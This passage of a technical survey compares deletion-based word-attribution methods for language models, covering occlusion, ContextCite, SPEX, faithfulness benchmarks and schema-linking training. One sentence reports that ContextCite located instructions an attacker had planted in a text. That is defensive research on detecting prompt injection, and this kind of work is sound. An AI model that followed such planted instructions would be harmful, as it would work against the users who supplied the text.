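Removing a whole phrase solves the problem for names, since "George Washington" as a unit scores 1. It doesn't help with "age" and "youngest", which are three positions apart. It also doesn't show how the words inside a phrase combine. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of "not interesting" in a negative review. Deleting "interesting" makes the review less negative, so deletion scores it as a negative word. Shapley values divide the phrase's effect between the two words, which also hides that "interesting" is positive by itself and "not" reverses it.

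Their method, Sampling and Occlusion, scores a word or phrase p by deleting it from many different surroundings:

φ(p) = (1/K) Σₖ [ s(p in surroundings k) − s(padding in surroundings k) ]

Sampling and Occlusion uses a language model trained on the same kind of text to replace the ten words nearest to the phrase p. The experimenter records the tested model's score, s, with p in place and again with padding tokens instead of p, then averages over K = 20 samples, which takes 40 runs per phrase. Input marginalization varies the word in the gap instead of the words around it.

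If the sampled words never include the duplicate or the partner, the score measures a word's effect when added alone. "Youngest" then scores 1 for the age column, because "age" is no longer there to indicate the same column. "Washington" scores 0 for the president because "George" is missing, while the whole name still scores 1. Subtracting the scores of the parts from the score of the phrase measures what the combination adds, which for the name is the full score of 1.

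Jin and colleagues tested the word scores against the weights of a simple classifier that adds up one number per word. For BERT on film reviews, Sampling and Occlusion scores had a correlation of 0.63 with those weights, compared with 0.22 for plain deletion. The correlations were 0.70 and 0.38 on Yelp reviews, but the gap was smaller on a task of identifying relations between people and organizations, where they were 0.80 and 0.76. They tested phrase scores against people's sentiment ratings of each phrase in the film reviews, and the correlations were 0.66 for Sampling and Occlusion and 0.41 for plain deletion.

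The word test somewhat favours Sampling and Occlusion, because a simple classifier gives a word the same weight in every sentence and the method removes the influence of the particular sentence by design. The low figure for plain deletion may partly reflect real differences in how a word affects BERT's output from one review to the next. Sampling and Occlusion is good for learning what "youngest" usually contributes, but less direct for learning what it contributed to this question. A duplicate outside the ten sampled words would still hide the effect, and Jin and colleagues suggest combining their method with Shapley values for such texts.

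### A linear model fitted to random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many parts at once and work out each part's effect statistically. They divide the text supplied to a language model into parts, usually sentences, and then delete a random half or so of them, keeping or removing each sentence with equal probability. They compute how probable the model's original response is given the shortened text and convert this to log-odds. After repeating this a few dozen times, they fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds y from the sentences that remain:

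y ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each vᵢ is 1 if sentence i remains and 0 if it is removed, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's score. The fitting method, the LASSO, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets most weights to exactly zero. This is reasonable when a response depends on only a few sentences. In theory, the number of removals then needs to grow only in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 removals were enough to fit a text of 98 sentences well.

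They tested ContextCite with 32 to 256 removals on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and on Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. The tasks were two kinds of question answering and summarizing news articles, with up to 1,000 examples of each. To compare methods, they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the response's log-probability fell. Even with 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. By definition, no method can beat leave-one-out when only one sentence is deleted, so ContextCite can only do better when several are deleted. It also needs less computation than leave-one-out on long texts, such as the Wikipedia articles in one dataset, which averaged 166 sentences.

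It also did well at finding instructions an attacker had planted in a text. It ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on the Llama model, and in 90% and 85% of attacks in two much smaller sets on Phi-3-mini.

Duplicates no longer score zero, but their scores shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. Suppose k sentences each contain the fact that the response depends on, and the measured probability of the output is either 0 or 1. Keeping one copy makes a difference only when all the others are missing, which has a probability of 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. With enough removals and no LASSO penalty, each copy's weight equals this probability. With two copies the weight is 1/2, the same as the Shapley value. With five it is 1/16, compared with a Shapley value of 1/5, and the penalty may well reduce it to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to fail when many sources repeat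 the same information. They recommend holding back a few random removals to check whether the fitted formula predicts them.

This check would reveal errors in both two-word cases. If either word is enough, the best linear formula predicts 1.25 with both words, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, but the true outputs are 1, 1 and 0. If both words are needed, it predicts 0.75, 0.25 and −0.25, but the true outputs are 1, 0 and 0. Each word has a weight of 1/2 in both cases, so the weights don't distinguish the cases, but the errors do because they have opposite signs.

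Such errors should be more common with words than with sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored the individual words of paragraphs, ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but it predicted the effects of random removals less accurately than it did with sentences. They suggest that a response depends on more words than sentences, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

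### Measuring the interaction itself

The information missing from a linear formula is the interaction between two words, meaning the part of their joint effect that isn't the sum of their separate effects. For words a and b it is

I = f(x) − f(x without a) − f(x without b) + f(x without both)

I is −1 if either word is enough, +1 if both are needed, and 0 if each contributes half. When both words support the output, a negative value therefore indicates duplication and a positive value indicates dependence. The eight-word question has 28 pairs, so scoring all the words and pairs takes 37 runs, which is few enough to do routinely. Deleting pairs would still not detect three words that duplicate one another, because deleting any two of them changes nothing.

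Testing larger sets one by one soon becomes impossible. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the important sets without trying them all. They write the output for any set S of remaining words as a sum over all sets T:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T)

The coefficient F(T) is added if S contains an even number of the words in T and subtracted if it contains an odd number. In the two-word cases, the pair's coefficient is I/4, so it is −1/4 for duplicates and +1/4 for words that are both needed. There are 2ⁿ coefficients, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that these involve few words, usually no more than five. It chooses which words to remove so that each large coefficient tends to fall into a separate group, then changes the removals in a planned way. Each change flips the coefficient's sign or leaves it alone, depending on which words are in T. SPEX identifies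 T from the pattern of flips, using the same mathematics used to correct errors in digital messages.

In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX identified "never fails" as an interaction, whereas methods that score single words gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores. For a question about a text of 128 sentences, the set of three sentences that SPEX ranked as most important exactly matched the three that people had marked as necessary for the answer. Across film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted the model's outputs after random removals up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions.

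But SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for an input of 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs roughly tenfold by using a regularity in the interactions. When three words have a large interaction, pairs of those words usually do too. Decision trees, which split the data on one word at a time, learn this kind of structure well. ProxySPEX fits a large collection of trees to the outputs from random removals, then computes the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe a model's response to an input. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) computes the interactions from the trees faster, so the trees can be deeper. If a model's interactions lack this regularity, the trees fit poorly, and Butler and colleagues warn that the results may misrepresent the model.

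*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human labellers listed which sentences mattered but did not record how those sentences combined. Agreement with their labels therefore supports the choice of sentences, but not the claim that the model needed them together.

Random removal also makes the problem of strange inputs worse. ContextCite, SPEX and ProxySPEX all delete about half the input in a typical run, which Pham and colleagues found far more damaging to classifiers than deleting a single token. The damage should matter less when whole sentences are deleted, because the remaining text usually stays grammatical. But when half the words are missing from "What is the age of the youngest teacher?", an apparent interaction may reflect how the model handles fragments more than how it interprets the question. For short questions, it is safer to delete single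 words and pairs, and to delete larger sets only when several words could plausibly refer to the same column.

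## Checking whether deletion scores are faithful

The examples with "age", "youngest" and "George Washington" came with a rule for how the model behaves, so it was easy to see where each score went wrong. Nobody has such a rule for a real network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, usually by changing the words that an attribution ranks highest and checking whether the output changes as much as the ranking implies.

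### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, defined two tests that are still standard:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Here r is the set of top-ranked words, and f is the probability of the answer the model gave on the full input. Comprehensiveness is high if deleting those words makes f fall sharply. Sufficiency is low if f barely changes when only those words are kept, so a good ranking has a low sufficiency score, despite the name.

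Suppose a model gives the age column a probability of 0.95 for "Where is the youngest teacher from?". One attribution ranks "youngest" first and "teacher" second, and another ranks "is" first and "youngest" second. The experimenter runs the model without the top word, without the top two, and with only those words:

| Ranking | Without top word | Without top two | Top word alone | Top two alone |
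|---|---|---|---|---|
| "youngest", "teacher" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| "is", "youngest" | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Removing words in the order of the first ranking lowers the output by 0.55 and then 0.65, so the average comprehensiveness is 0.60. The falls for sufficiency are 0.15 and 0.05, which average 0.10. The second ranking is worse on both tests, with a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.50. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens instead of fixed numbers of words, because their inputs average 16 tokens in one dataset and 4,761 in another.

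The two tests can disagree about the same word, so both are worth reporting. If either "age" or "youngest" is enough to indicate the age column, "age" has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but also a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible score for a word that matters. If the model needs both "George" and "Washington", "George" has a perfect comprehensiveness of 1 but also a sufficiency of 1, the worst possible score on that test.

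A deletion curve applies region perturbation to text without requiring a cutoff. The experimenter removes words in ranked order until none are left and plots the probability after each removal. The area under the curve is small if the important words were removed first. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the words back in the same order, so a large area is better. These curves test the whole ranking, but many of their points come from fragments that no user would type.

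How far the predicted probability falls depends on the model as well as the word ranking. For one BERT-based classifier of film reviews, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, and the best method that DeYoung and colleagues tried reached 0.187. The higher score is hard to interpret without the random baseline, and a higher score on a different model does not necessarily mean a better attribution.

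### Agreement with people

*ERASER* also includes words and passages that people marked as evidence for the correct answer. An attribution that agrees with them is plausible but not necessarily faithful. Suppose annotators mark "youngest" as the word that refers to age, but a model picks the age column whenever the question contains "teacher", because most questions about teachers in its training data were about their ages. A faithful attribution would rank "teacher" first and disagree with the annotators. A method that highlighted adjectives would agree with them even though the model relied on "teacher".

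Something similar happened with attention weights, which indicate how much a network draws on each position. In one dataset, the task is to identify what a medical article reports about a treatment's effect. On a measure of agreement with people's judgments, where a perfect ranking scores 1, attention scored 0.506 and random rankings scored 0.014. But removing the tokens with the most attention had almost no effect on the model's output on average (a comprehensiveness of −0.002, against −0.001 for random tokens). The model was poor at this task, so it may not have used much of the evidence. On film reviews, where the model was very accurate, attention again matched people's judgments better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

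Deletion scores can be faithful even when they disagree with human labels. Annotators often mark only enough text to justify an answer, and a model may use other evidence that is just as good. Human labels are the right standard for judging whether a system links words to the correct columns, but they can't establish which words a particular model used.

### When the test repeats the measurement

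Removal tests can be circular when they check deletion scores. In the example above, "youngest" is the top-ranked word, and its deletion score and comprehensiveness are both 0.55 because they come from the same two runs of the model. If the test removes one word and uses the same replacement as the deletion score, no ranking can score higher than leave-one-out. If part of the deletion score comes from damage to the sentence, the test repeats that damage and appears to confirm the score.

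The test becomes informative when it removes several words at once, because single deletions may not predict joint effects, or when it uses a different replacement from the one used to compute the scores. However, a method tends to do better on tests that remove words the same way it does, as Pham and colleagues found with input marginalization.

A model's behaviour on cut-up text can even give worthless attributions good scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows this by adding a detector for the cut-up inputs used in the tests, so that the system can answer them differently. On the medical articles, the comprehensiveness of random rankings rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the accuracy measure on intact articles stayed at 58.2. Ordinary models have no such detector, but these tests also give them text unlike their training data, and nothing in training determines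 how they should respond to it.

### Retraining after the removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", which is meant to remove the effect of strange inputs. The experimenter scores the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy should mean that useful information was removed.

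On ImageNet, a network correctly classified 76.68% of intact images but only 0.5% after Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers used retraining to compare attribution methods, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy gradient estimates, clearly did better.

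ROAR measures which inputs carry information that some network could learn to use, which differs from what the original network uses. The ROAR paper's own demonstration illustrates the difference. It uses data with 16 numbers per example, only four of which depend on the label, and a ranking that treats the other 12 as most important. Without retraining, removing those 12 quickly lowered accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone, and the paper concludes that ROAR correctly exposed a bad ranking. But all 16 numbers also contain a shared noise term, and the formula for the data implies that the original model uses the 12 to cancel it. If one number is signal plus noise and another is noise alone, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. The original model therefore did depend on the 12, even though a retrained model could do without them by using the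 remaining four to cancel the noise.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that duplicated information causes a related problem, because accuracy may not fall until every copy is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the test is persistently biased towards blurry heat maps. In text, the gap left by a deleted word could itself become a clue. If an attribution always picks out the adjective in questions about age, a retrained model could learn that a missing word before "teacher" means the question is about age.

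Retraining on altered data after scoring is therefore a poor way to test a claim about what a pretrained model had already learned. It is better to train the model to tolerate missing words first, then score and test that same model. Hase and colleagues do this with counterfactual training. In 2024, Andreas Madsen and colleagues built a faithfulness test on the same idea, fine-tuning masked language models on partly masked text so that masks are ordinary input. This addresses the objection about damage, but the test is still circular because scores computed by masking words have an advantage on a test that also masks words. The results also describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original pretrained one.

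### Rewriting the important words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid more of the circularity by rewriting words in the final test instead of removing them. An attribution method ranks the words of a text by their importance to Gemma-2b's answer, and a second language model, the editor, tries to change that answer by rewriting the top 10%. If the answer stays the same, the editor gets the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. With a better ranking, the editor should need to rewrite fewer words.

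They tried three editors on 200 texts from each of three datasets. These are the average percentages of tokens the smallest editor needed, with lower figures better:

| Ranking method | Film sentences | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma fine-tuned for the task* | | | |
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
| Deletion | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
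| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |
| *Gemma trained to follow instructions* | | | |
| Gradient size | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Deletion | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear formula to the model's outputs after many random removals. Gradient size is the sum of the absolute values of a token's derivatives.

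Deletion clearly beat random rankings for the fine-tuned model on film texts. This is better evidence for deletion scores than another removal test would be, because the editor writes a fluent new text instead of leaving a gap. The advantage was much smaller for the instruction-trained model and disappeared on news topics, where no method consistently beat random rankings. The differences may look smaller than they are, since a text whose answer never changes still counts as 50%.

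The choice of test mattered most for the instruction-trained model. The rankings of attribution methods on this model agreed well across the three editors but poorly across erasing, special tokens and blocked attention. On the fine-tuned model, all seven ways of changing the text gave similar rankings. The disagreement among simple removal tests on the instruction-trained model is a good reason to distrust them on general-purpose chat models.

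The editor also creates problems. It receives the target answer, so it may change Gemma's answer by inserting new words that strongly suggest the target, whichever words were removed. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that it may exploit shortcuts in Gemma's behaviour. The test favours methods that find words whose replacement easily changes the answer, even if those words didn't support the original one.

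### Planting words that must matter

Another approach is to train a classifier so that the experimenter already knows which tokens it relies on. In 2022, Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues proposed doing this by planting shortcuts, made-up tokens that indicate the label, in the training data. A good attribution should rank those tokens first.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, puts the rule in the instructions instead. The models, released in autumn 2026, read a text and a question and return a probability for each permitted answer in a single run. The text is a routine medical note, and the models normally give a probability below 0.02 that it needs immediate care. The instructions tell them to answer that it does if the note contains a code word such as "velvet". The code word has no medical meaning, so a model that follows the rule must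 be using that word.

The attribution tests covered four models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and counted only the cases where a model obeyed the rule. The figures are the average share of the planted words that each method placed at the top of its ranking:

| Rule | Tests | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Either of two is enough | 28 | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
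| Any of three is enough | 28 | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| Both of two are needed | 26 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

Leave-one-out fails when two words are interchangeable, but less badly than the theory predicts. Both words should score zero, because deleting one leaves the other in place. In practice, the probability stayed between 0.97 and 0.999 after one deletion, and the tiny drop was presumably often enough to rank a code word above the rest of the note. A ranking can therefore look good even when the scores are close to zero, which is a problem for anyone who sets a minimum score for a link.

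Delaunay also deleted pairs of words and computed the interaction between the words in each pair. When computed from probabilities, these interactions recovered the full rule in 79% of tests where either word was enough and 96% of tests where both were needed. They recovered it in only 4% of tests where any of three words was enough, because the third word is still enough after two are deleted.

Planted rules provide the clearest evidence that a method can find a dependence, because the correct answer doesn't come from a removal test or from human judgement about natural text. But the planted dependence is unusually simple. A rule that names "velvet" in the instructions is much more explicit than whatever connects "youngest" with a column called age, so a method that finds the first may miss the second.

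### Comparisons in 2026

The same study ran removal tests and human comparisons on 100 ordinary inputs, using only the smallest model. These results are for pairs of sentences where the model decides whether the second follows from the first:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Area under deletion curve | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.320 | 0.591 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.238 | 0.575 |
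| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.197 | 0.565 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.510 | 0.216 |

Leave-one-out agreed best with the words people had highlighted but did worst of the three on both removal tests. The two sampling methods delete many words at once, as these tests do, so the circularity may explain some of their lead. Leave-one-out had the best insertion curve (0.790) and came second on sufficiency. Delaunay used 512 random removals per input for the sampling methods. KernelSHAP's rankings from 128 removals had a correlation of only 0.67 with its rankings from 1,024, compared with 0.84 for those from 512. Too few removals could explain a poor result for KernelSHAP elsewhere, perhaps including the Gemma study.

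Replacing words with a mask string instead of deleting them raised the comprehensiveness of random rankings from 0.195 to 0.297 and lowered that of leave-one-out rankings to 0.526, shrinking the gap between them from 0.40 to 0.23. The mask apparently disturbed the model's predictions wherever it appeared, which made important words harder to distinguish from the rest.

Shilpika and colleagues compared their probabilistic method with occlusion, LIME, two gradient methods and ReAgent, which swaps tokens for plausible alternatives. They used six small models and seven prompts, including unfinished stories and the trick question "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?". Three of their four measures were comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a version of the deletion curve. The fourth, infidelity, measures how well the scores predict the change in the model's output when words are removed. If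 "George" and "Washington" each score 1, the predicted fall from removing both is 2. If the output falls by only 1, the squared error is 1.

They report that their method did better than the others or came close in most cases, and they plot the results without ranking the methods overall. The study therefore doesn't establish whether occlusion beats gradients, and even with a ranking, seven prompts would be too few to settle it.

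The benchmark for Jacobian Scopes is much larger, with six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In one dataset, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and in the other, the last word of an English translation from German. But the benchmark compares gradient methods only with one another and with random rankings, so the strong results for Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope don't show that gradients beat deletion.

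Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 show that a ranking of attribution methods can depend on what replaces the deleted tokens, so such rankings should be read with caution. They tested the same attributions with two replacements, zero vectors and padding tokens. For the 1-billion-parameter version on story passages, the product of gradient and input scored −1.56 and Integrated Gradients −0.69 with zero vectors, but they scored −0.80 and −0.81 with padding (lower is better). For the 4-billion-parameter version on translation, Integrated Gradients beat every Jacobian Scope with zero vectors but lost to Temperature Scope with padding.

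## Training a word-to-concept linker from deletion scores

Deletion scores that are too noisy to explain one sentence can still be useful as training data, because a model trained on thousands of sentences can learn the patterns their scores share. The erasing-then-awakening method, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, uses this to train a network that links the words of a new question to columns and tables. It starts from questions paired with their correct SQL queries. A table of deletion scores between words and concepts, called a pseudo-alignment, replaces hand-labeled links as the training labels. "Awakening" refers to the view that BERT already learned such links in pretraining and that the extra training only brings them out.

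### Learning which concepts a question mentions

The correct query for "Where is the youngest teacher from?" contains the table teacher and the columns hometown and age. These are presumably the concepts that the question mentions, though the query doesn't show which word refers to which column. Liu and colleagues give every table, column and cell value in the query the label lₖ = 1, and every other concept 0.

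These labels require no extra annotation once the query exists, but some will be wrong. For example, a query that combines two tables must include the columns used to match their rows, but people rarely mention those columns in their questions.

BERT receives the question and the names of all the concepts as one sequence, with separators between them. It computes a vector qₙ for each word of the question and a vector eₖ for each concept, located at the first token of the concept's name. A small classifier turns each concept's vector into the probability that the question mentions it:

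pₖ = σ(w · eₖ)

Here w is a list of learned weights, and σ converts log-odds to a probability. Because the question and the names are in the same input, erasing a word can change the vector for age.

### Erasing one word at a time

Once the classifier has finished training, Liu and colleagues replace one word of the question at a time with the unknown-word token and run the classifier again. If p̂ₙₖ is the new probability for concept k after they erase word n, the entry in the pseudo-alignment is

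Δₙₖ = lₖ · max(0, pₖ − p̂ₙₖ)

This is an ordinary deletion score in probability, except that the factor lₖ sets the scores of concepts outside the query to zero, and the maximum sets negative scores to zero.

The paper illustrates the method with the question "How many total games were at braly stadium", for a table with a column called Venue. The classifier gives Venue a probability of 0.92, which falls to 0.65 without "stadium", so "stadium" scores 0.27. The other seven words score between 0.02 and 0.12. Even in this example, the scores are only partly right, because "braly", which is half of the stadium's name, scores 0.08, less than "at" (0.11) or "games" (0.12).

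For the teacher question, the pseudo-alignment might look like this. All the numbers are invented:

| Erased word | Fall for age (from 0.93) | Fall for hometown (from 0.88) | Fall for teacher (from 0.97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| where | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0 |
| is | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| the | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| youngest | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| teacher | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| from | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

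If erasing "from" raised the probability of age to 0.95, the pair's score would be slightly negative but recorded as zero. Erasing the right word lowers each concept's probability the most, but erasing "is" also lowers the probability of age by 0.12, probably because it damages the sentence.

### Training the linking module

The linking module sits on top of BERT, next to the classifier. It scores every pair of a word and a concept by comparing their vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into shares:

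gₙₖ = (Wₑeₖ) · (W_q qₙ) / √d

αₙₖ = exp(gₙₖ) / Σᵢ exp(gᵢₖ)

Wₑ and W_q are tables of learned weights, and d is the length of the vector eₖ. The sum in the second formula runs over the words of the question, so the shares of all the words add up to 1 for each concept. Training adjusts the weights to maximize

Σₙ Σₖ Δₙₖ · ln αₙₖ

A word with a large fall has a large weight in this sum, so training raises its share and lowers the other words' shares. Liu and colleagues repeat the erasing and the training for up to 50 passes through the data. The classifier and the linking module use the same BERT, so the falls may change between passes as training updates BERT. The whole process took about 16 hours on one graphics card for Spider's 7,000 training questions.

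A new question comes without a query, so the labels lₖ are not available and the classifier's own judgement takes their place. The system links word n to concept k if the pair meets three conditions:

- αₙₖ is greater than τ / |cₖ|, where |cₖ| is the number of tokens in the concept's name. The threshold τ is 0.2 for databases and 0.3 for entities.
- αₙₖ is higher than the word's share for any other concept.
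- pₖ is at least 0.5.

Dividing by |cₖ| lowers the threshold for columns with longer names. The column "winning captain" has two tokens and a threshold of 0.1, so both words can pass even if they split the share. For a column with a one-token name, at most four words can pass.

Suppose the trained module gives "youngest" a share of 0.69 for age and 0.05 for hometown, and gives "from" its highest share, 0.17, for hometown. The system would link "youngest" to age and leave "from" unlinked. Liu and colleagues report three links for this question: "where" to hometown, "youngest" to age, and "teacher" to the table teacher.

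### What the training objective asks for

For one concept in one question, it is possible to work out which shares are best. Let S be the sum of the falls for that concept, and let tₙ = Δₙ / S be each word's part of the sum. The loss is the objective with its sign reversed, and it splits into two terms:

−Σ Δₙ ln αₙ = S · [ −Σ tₙ ln tₙ + Σ tₙ ln( tₙ / αₙ ) ]

The first term doesn't depend on the module. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Its negative is the sum of tₙ ln(αₙ/tₙ). Because ln z is never more than z − 1, this sum is at most the sum of αₙ − tₙ, which is at most 0. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when αₙ = tₙ for every word, so the loss is lowest when the shares equal the falls divided by their sum.

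For age in the invented table, this target is 0.05 for "where", 0.22 for "is", 0.02 for "the", 0.55 for "youngest", 0.16 for "teacher" and 0 for "from". The inference rule would link "is" to age if applied directly to these numbers, because 0.22 is above the threshold of 0.2 and higher than the word's targets for the other two concepts.

Giving nearly all the share to the correct word scores badly on this objective. If the module gave "youngest" a share of 0.90 and each of the other five words 0.02, the loss would be 1.01. Equal shares for all six words would give a loss of 0.99, and matching the target exactly would give 0.65. Taken alone, this question trains the module away from the correct link and towards the noisy deletion scores.

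The method has to discard negative scores because, with a negative Δₙ, the module could improve the objective without limit by pushing that word's share towards zero.

*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) had already used normalized deletion effects as a training target. It measured how removing each input changed a predictive model's error, divided each effect by the sum of the effects, and trained a second model to match the resulting distribution by minimizing the same divergence. The aim was to explain the first model's predictions quickly. The main mathematical difference is the factor S, which gives concepts with large falls more weight in erasing-then-awakening, whereas *CXPlain* weights every example equally.

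### Why the linker does better than its labels

On SQUALL, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, the linking module learned to make better links than the ones it was trained to reproduce. Liu and colleagues tested using the normalized falls directly as links, dividing them by their sum in one version and applying a softmax in another. Neither version gave satisfactory links, while the trained module did well throughout training.

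The softmax version fails because the falls are so small that their exponentials are all close to 1, which makes the resulting scores nearly equal. In the stadium example, a softmax of the eight falls gives "stadium" 0.15 and "how" 0.12, so no word passes the threshold of 0.2. Dividing each fall by their sum gives "stadium" 0.375 and every other word less than 0.17, so only "stadium" passes. The poor results of the version that divides by the sum therefore need another explanation.

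Liu and colleagues observe that the falls are generally small and differ less than they had expected. They suggest that training encourages the module to detect the subtle differences and strengthen them. The trained module does strengthen them, but the objective doesn't reward this on any single question, because making the shares sharper than the target raises the loss. The sharpening has to come from learning on many questions together.

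Training probably removes accidental links by averaging over questions. Suppose three questions contain both "is" and "youngest" and refer to a column of ages, and the module treats the two words the same way in all three. The best share for each word is then the sum of its falls over the three questions, divided by the sum of all words' falls. Suppose the falls are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40 for "youngest" and 0.12, 0 and 0 for "is", and the totals for all words are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.45 (all invented numbers). "Youngest" then gets 0.69 and "is" gets 0.09, so the accidental fall for "is" in the first question no longer produces a link. A real module is much more flexible and might memorize the accidents in its training questions, but it can't use them to link the words of a new question.

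Good evidence from a related problem suggests that this can work. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on noisy, low-compute estimates of importance scores, including Shapley values for image patches. The networks' predictions were consistently more accurate than the estimates they were trained on. In one experiment on the value of individual training images, estimates from five samples had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values, and the predictions of a network trained on those estimates reached 0.81. The advantage tended to grow with the number of training examples.

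Covert and colleagues proved that label errors that average out to zero only slow training down. Their networks minimize squared error, for which the best prediction is the average label, just as the best shares above are a weighted average of the targets. Biased labels therefore make the network learn the wrong function however much data it has, and an estimator with a known bias gave poor results in their experiments.

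Erasing-then-awakening has both kinds of error. Errors that vary between questions should average out, but damage that the unknown-word token causes every time should not. Setting negative scores to zero also adds bias. If erasing an irrelevant word is equally likely to raise or lower the probability by 0.04, this step raises the word's average score from zero to 0.02. Ten such words would have a combined weight of 0.20, compared with 0.30 for "youngest" in the invented table.

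The factor S may also help when two words indicate the same concept. In "What is the age of the youngest teacher?", both "age" and "youngest" indicate the concept age, and the falls for that concept might be 0.002 for "age", 0.001 for "youngest" and 0.004 for "is". Dividing by the sum gives "is" more than half of the total, which produces a wrong link. In training, these falls have a combined weight of only 0.007, compared with 0.55 for the earlier question, so they have almost no effect. The module can learn each link from questions that contain only one of the two words, then apply both links here.

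Liu and colleagues' published experiments don't separate these explanations. A simple test would be to train the linker on increasing numbers of questions. If averaging explains the linker's lead over the normalized falls, that lead should grow.

### Comparison with human links

The results could be checked against two datasets of human links. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Re-examining the Role of Schema Linking in Text-to-SQL*, produced the links for Spider, known as SPIDER-L. A program first matched the words of each question with the names in its correct query, and three computer science students then corrected the result. The program couldn't, for example, connect "altitude" with a column called elevation. Its F1 against the final links was 77.5 for columns and 80.1 for tables. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision, the share of a system's links that are right, and R is recall,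 the share of the human links that it finds.

The other dataset is SQUALL, from Shi, Zhao and colleagues' *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries* (2020). They wrote SQL queries for 11,276 questions and matched about half of the questions' words to the corresponding parts of the queries. In a pilot, the two annotators agreed on 75.1% of the alignments at first and 93.3% after discussion, so the task isn't entirely clear even to people.

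These are the F1 scores on the development sets:

| System | Training labels | SPIDER-L columns | SPIDER-L tables | SQUALL columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | None | 65.1 | 73.6 | 59.4 |
| Similarity of BERT's vectors | None | 10.8 | 9.8 | 15.7 |
| Contrastive training | Concepts in the query | 75.3 | 80.3 | 37.8 |
| Erasing-then-awakening | Concepts in the query | 82.5 | 83.1 | 69.0 |
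| Full supervision | Human links | 82.3 | 82.2 | 75.8 |

The comparison with contrastive training is the most informative about deletion scores, because both systems learn from the same labels. The contrastive system scores each concept by its highest similarity to any word in the question, and learns to score the concepts in the query above the others. It doesn't erase anything. Erasing-then-awakening was 7.2 points better on SPIDER-L columns and 31.2 points better on SQUALL, where the contrastive system did worse than string matching. Deletion scores therefore seem to add a lot of information beyond which concepts a question mentions.

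On SPIDER-L, the method matched systems trained on human links. It was more precise for columns (86.1 against 82.6) but found fewer of them (79.3 against 82.0). On SQUALL, it fell 6.8 points short of full supervision, mostly because its recall was lower (62.4 against 72.8).

The supervised systems' scores are not an upper bound, though, because both systems learned to link and to write SQL at the same time, and neither had the architecture of Liu and colleagues' linker. Training that linker on the human links would have measured more cleanly how much performance is lost by using the pseudo-alignment instead.

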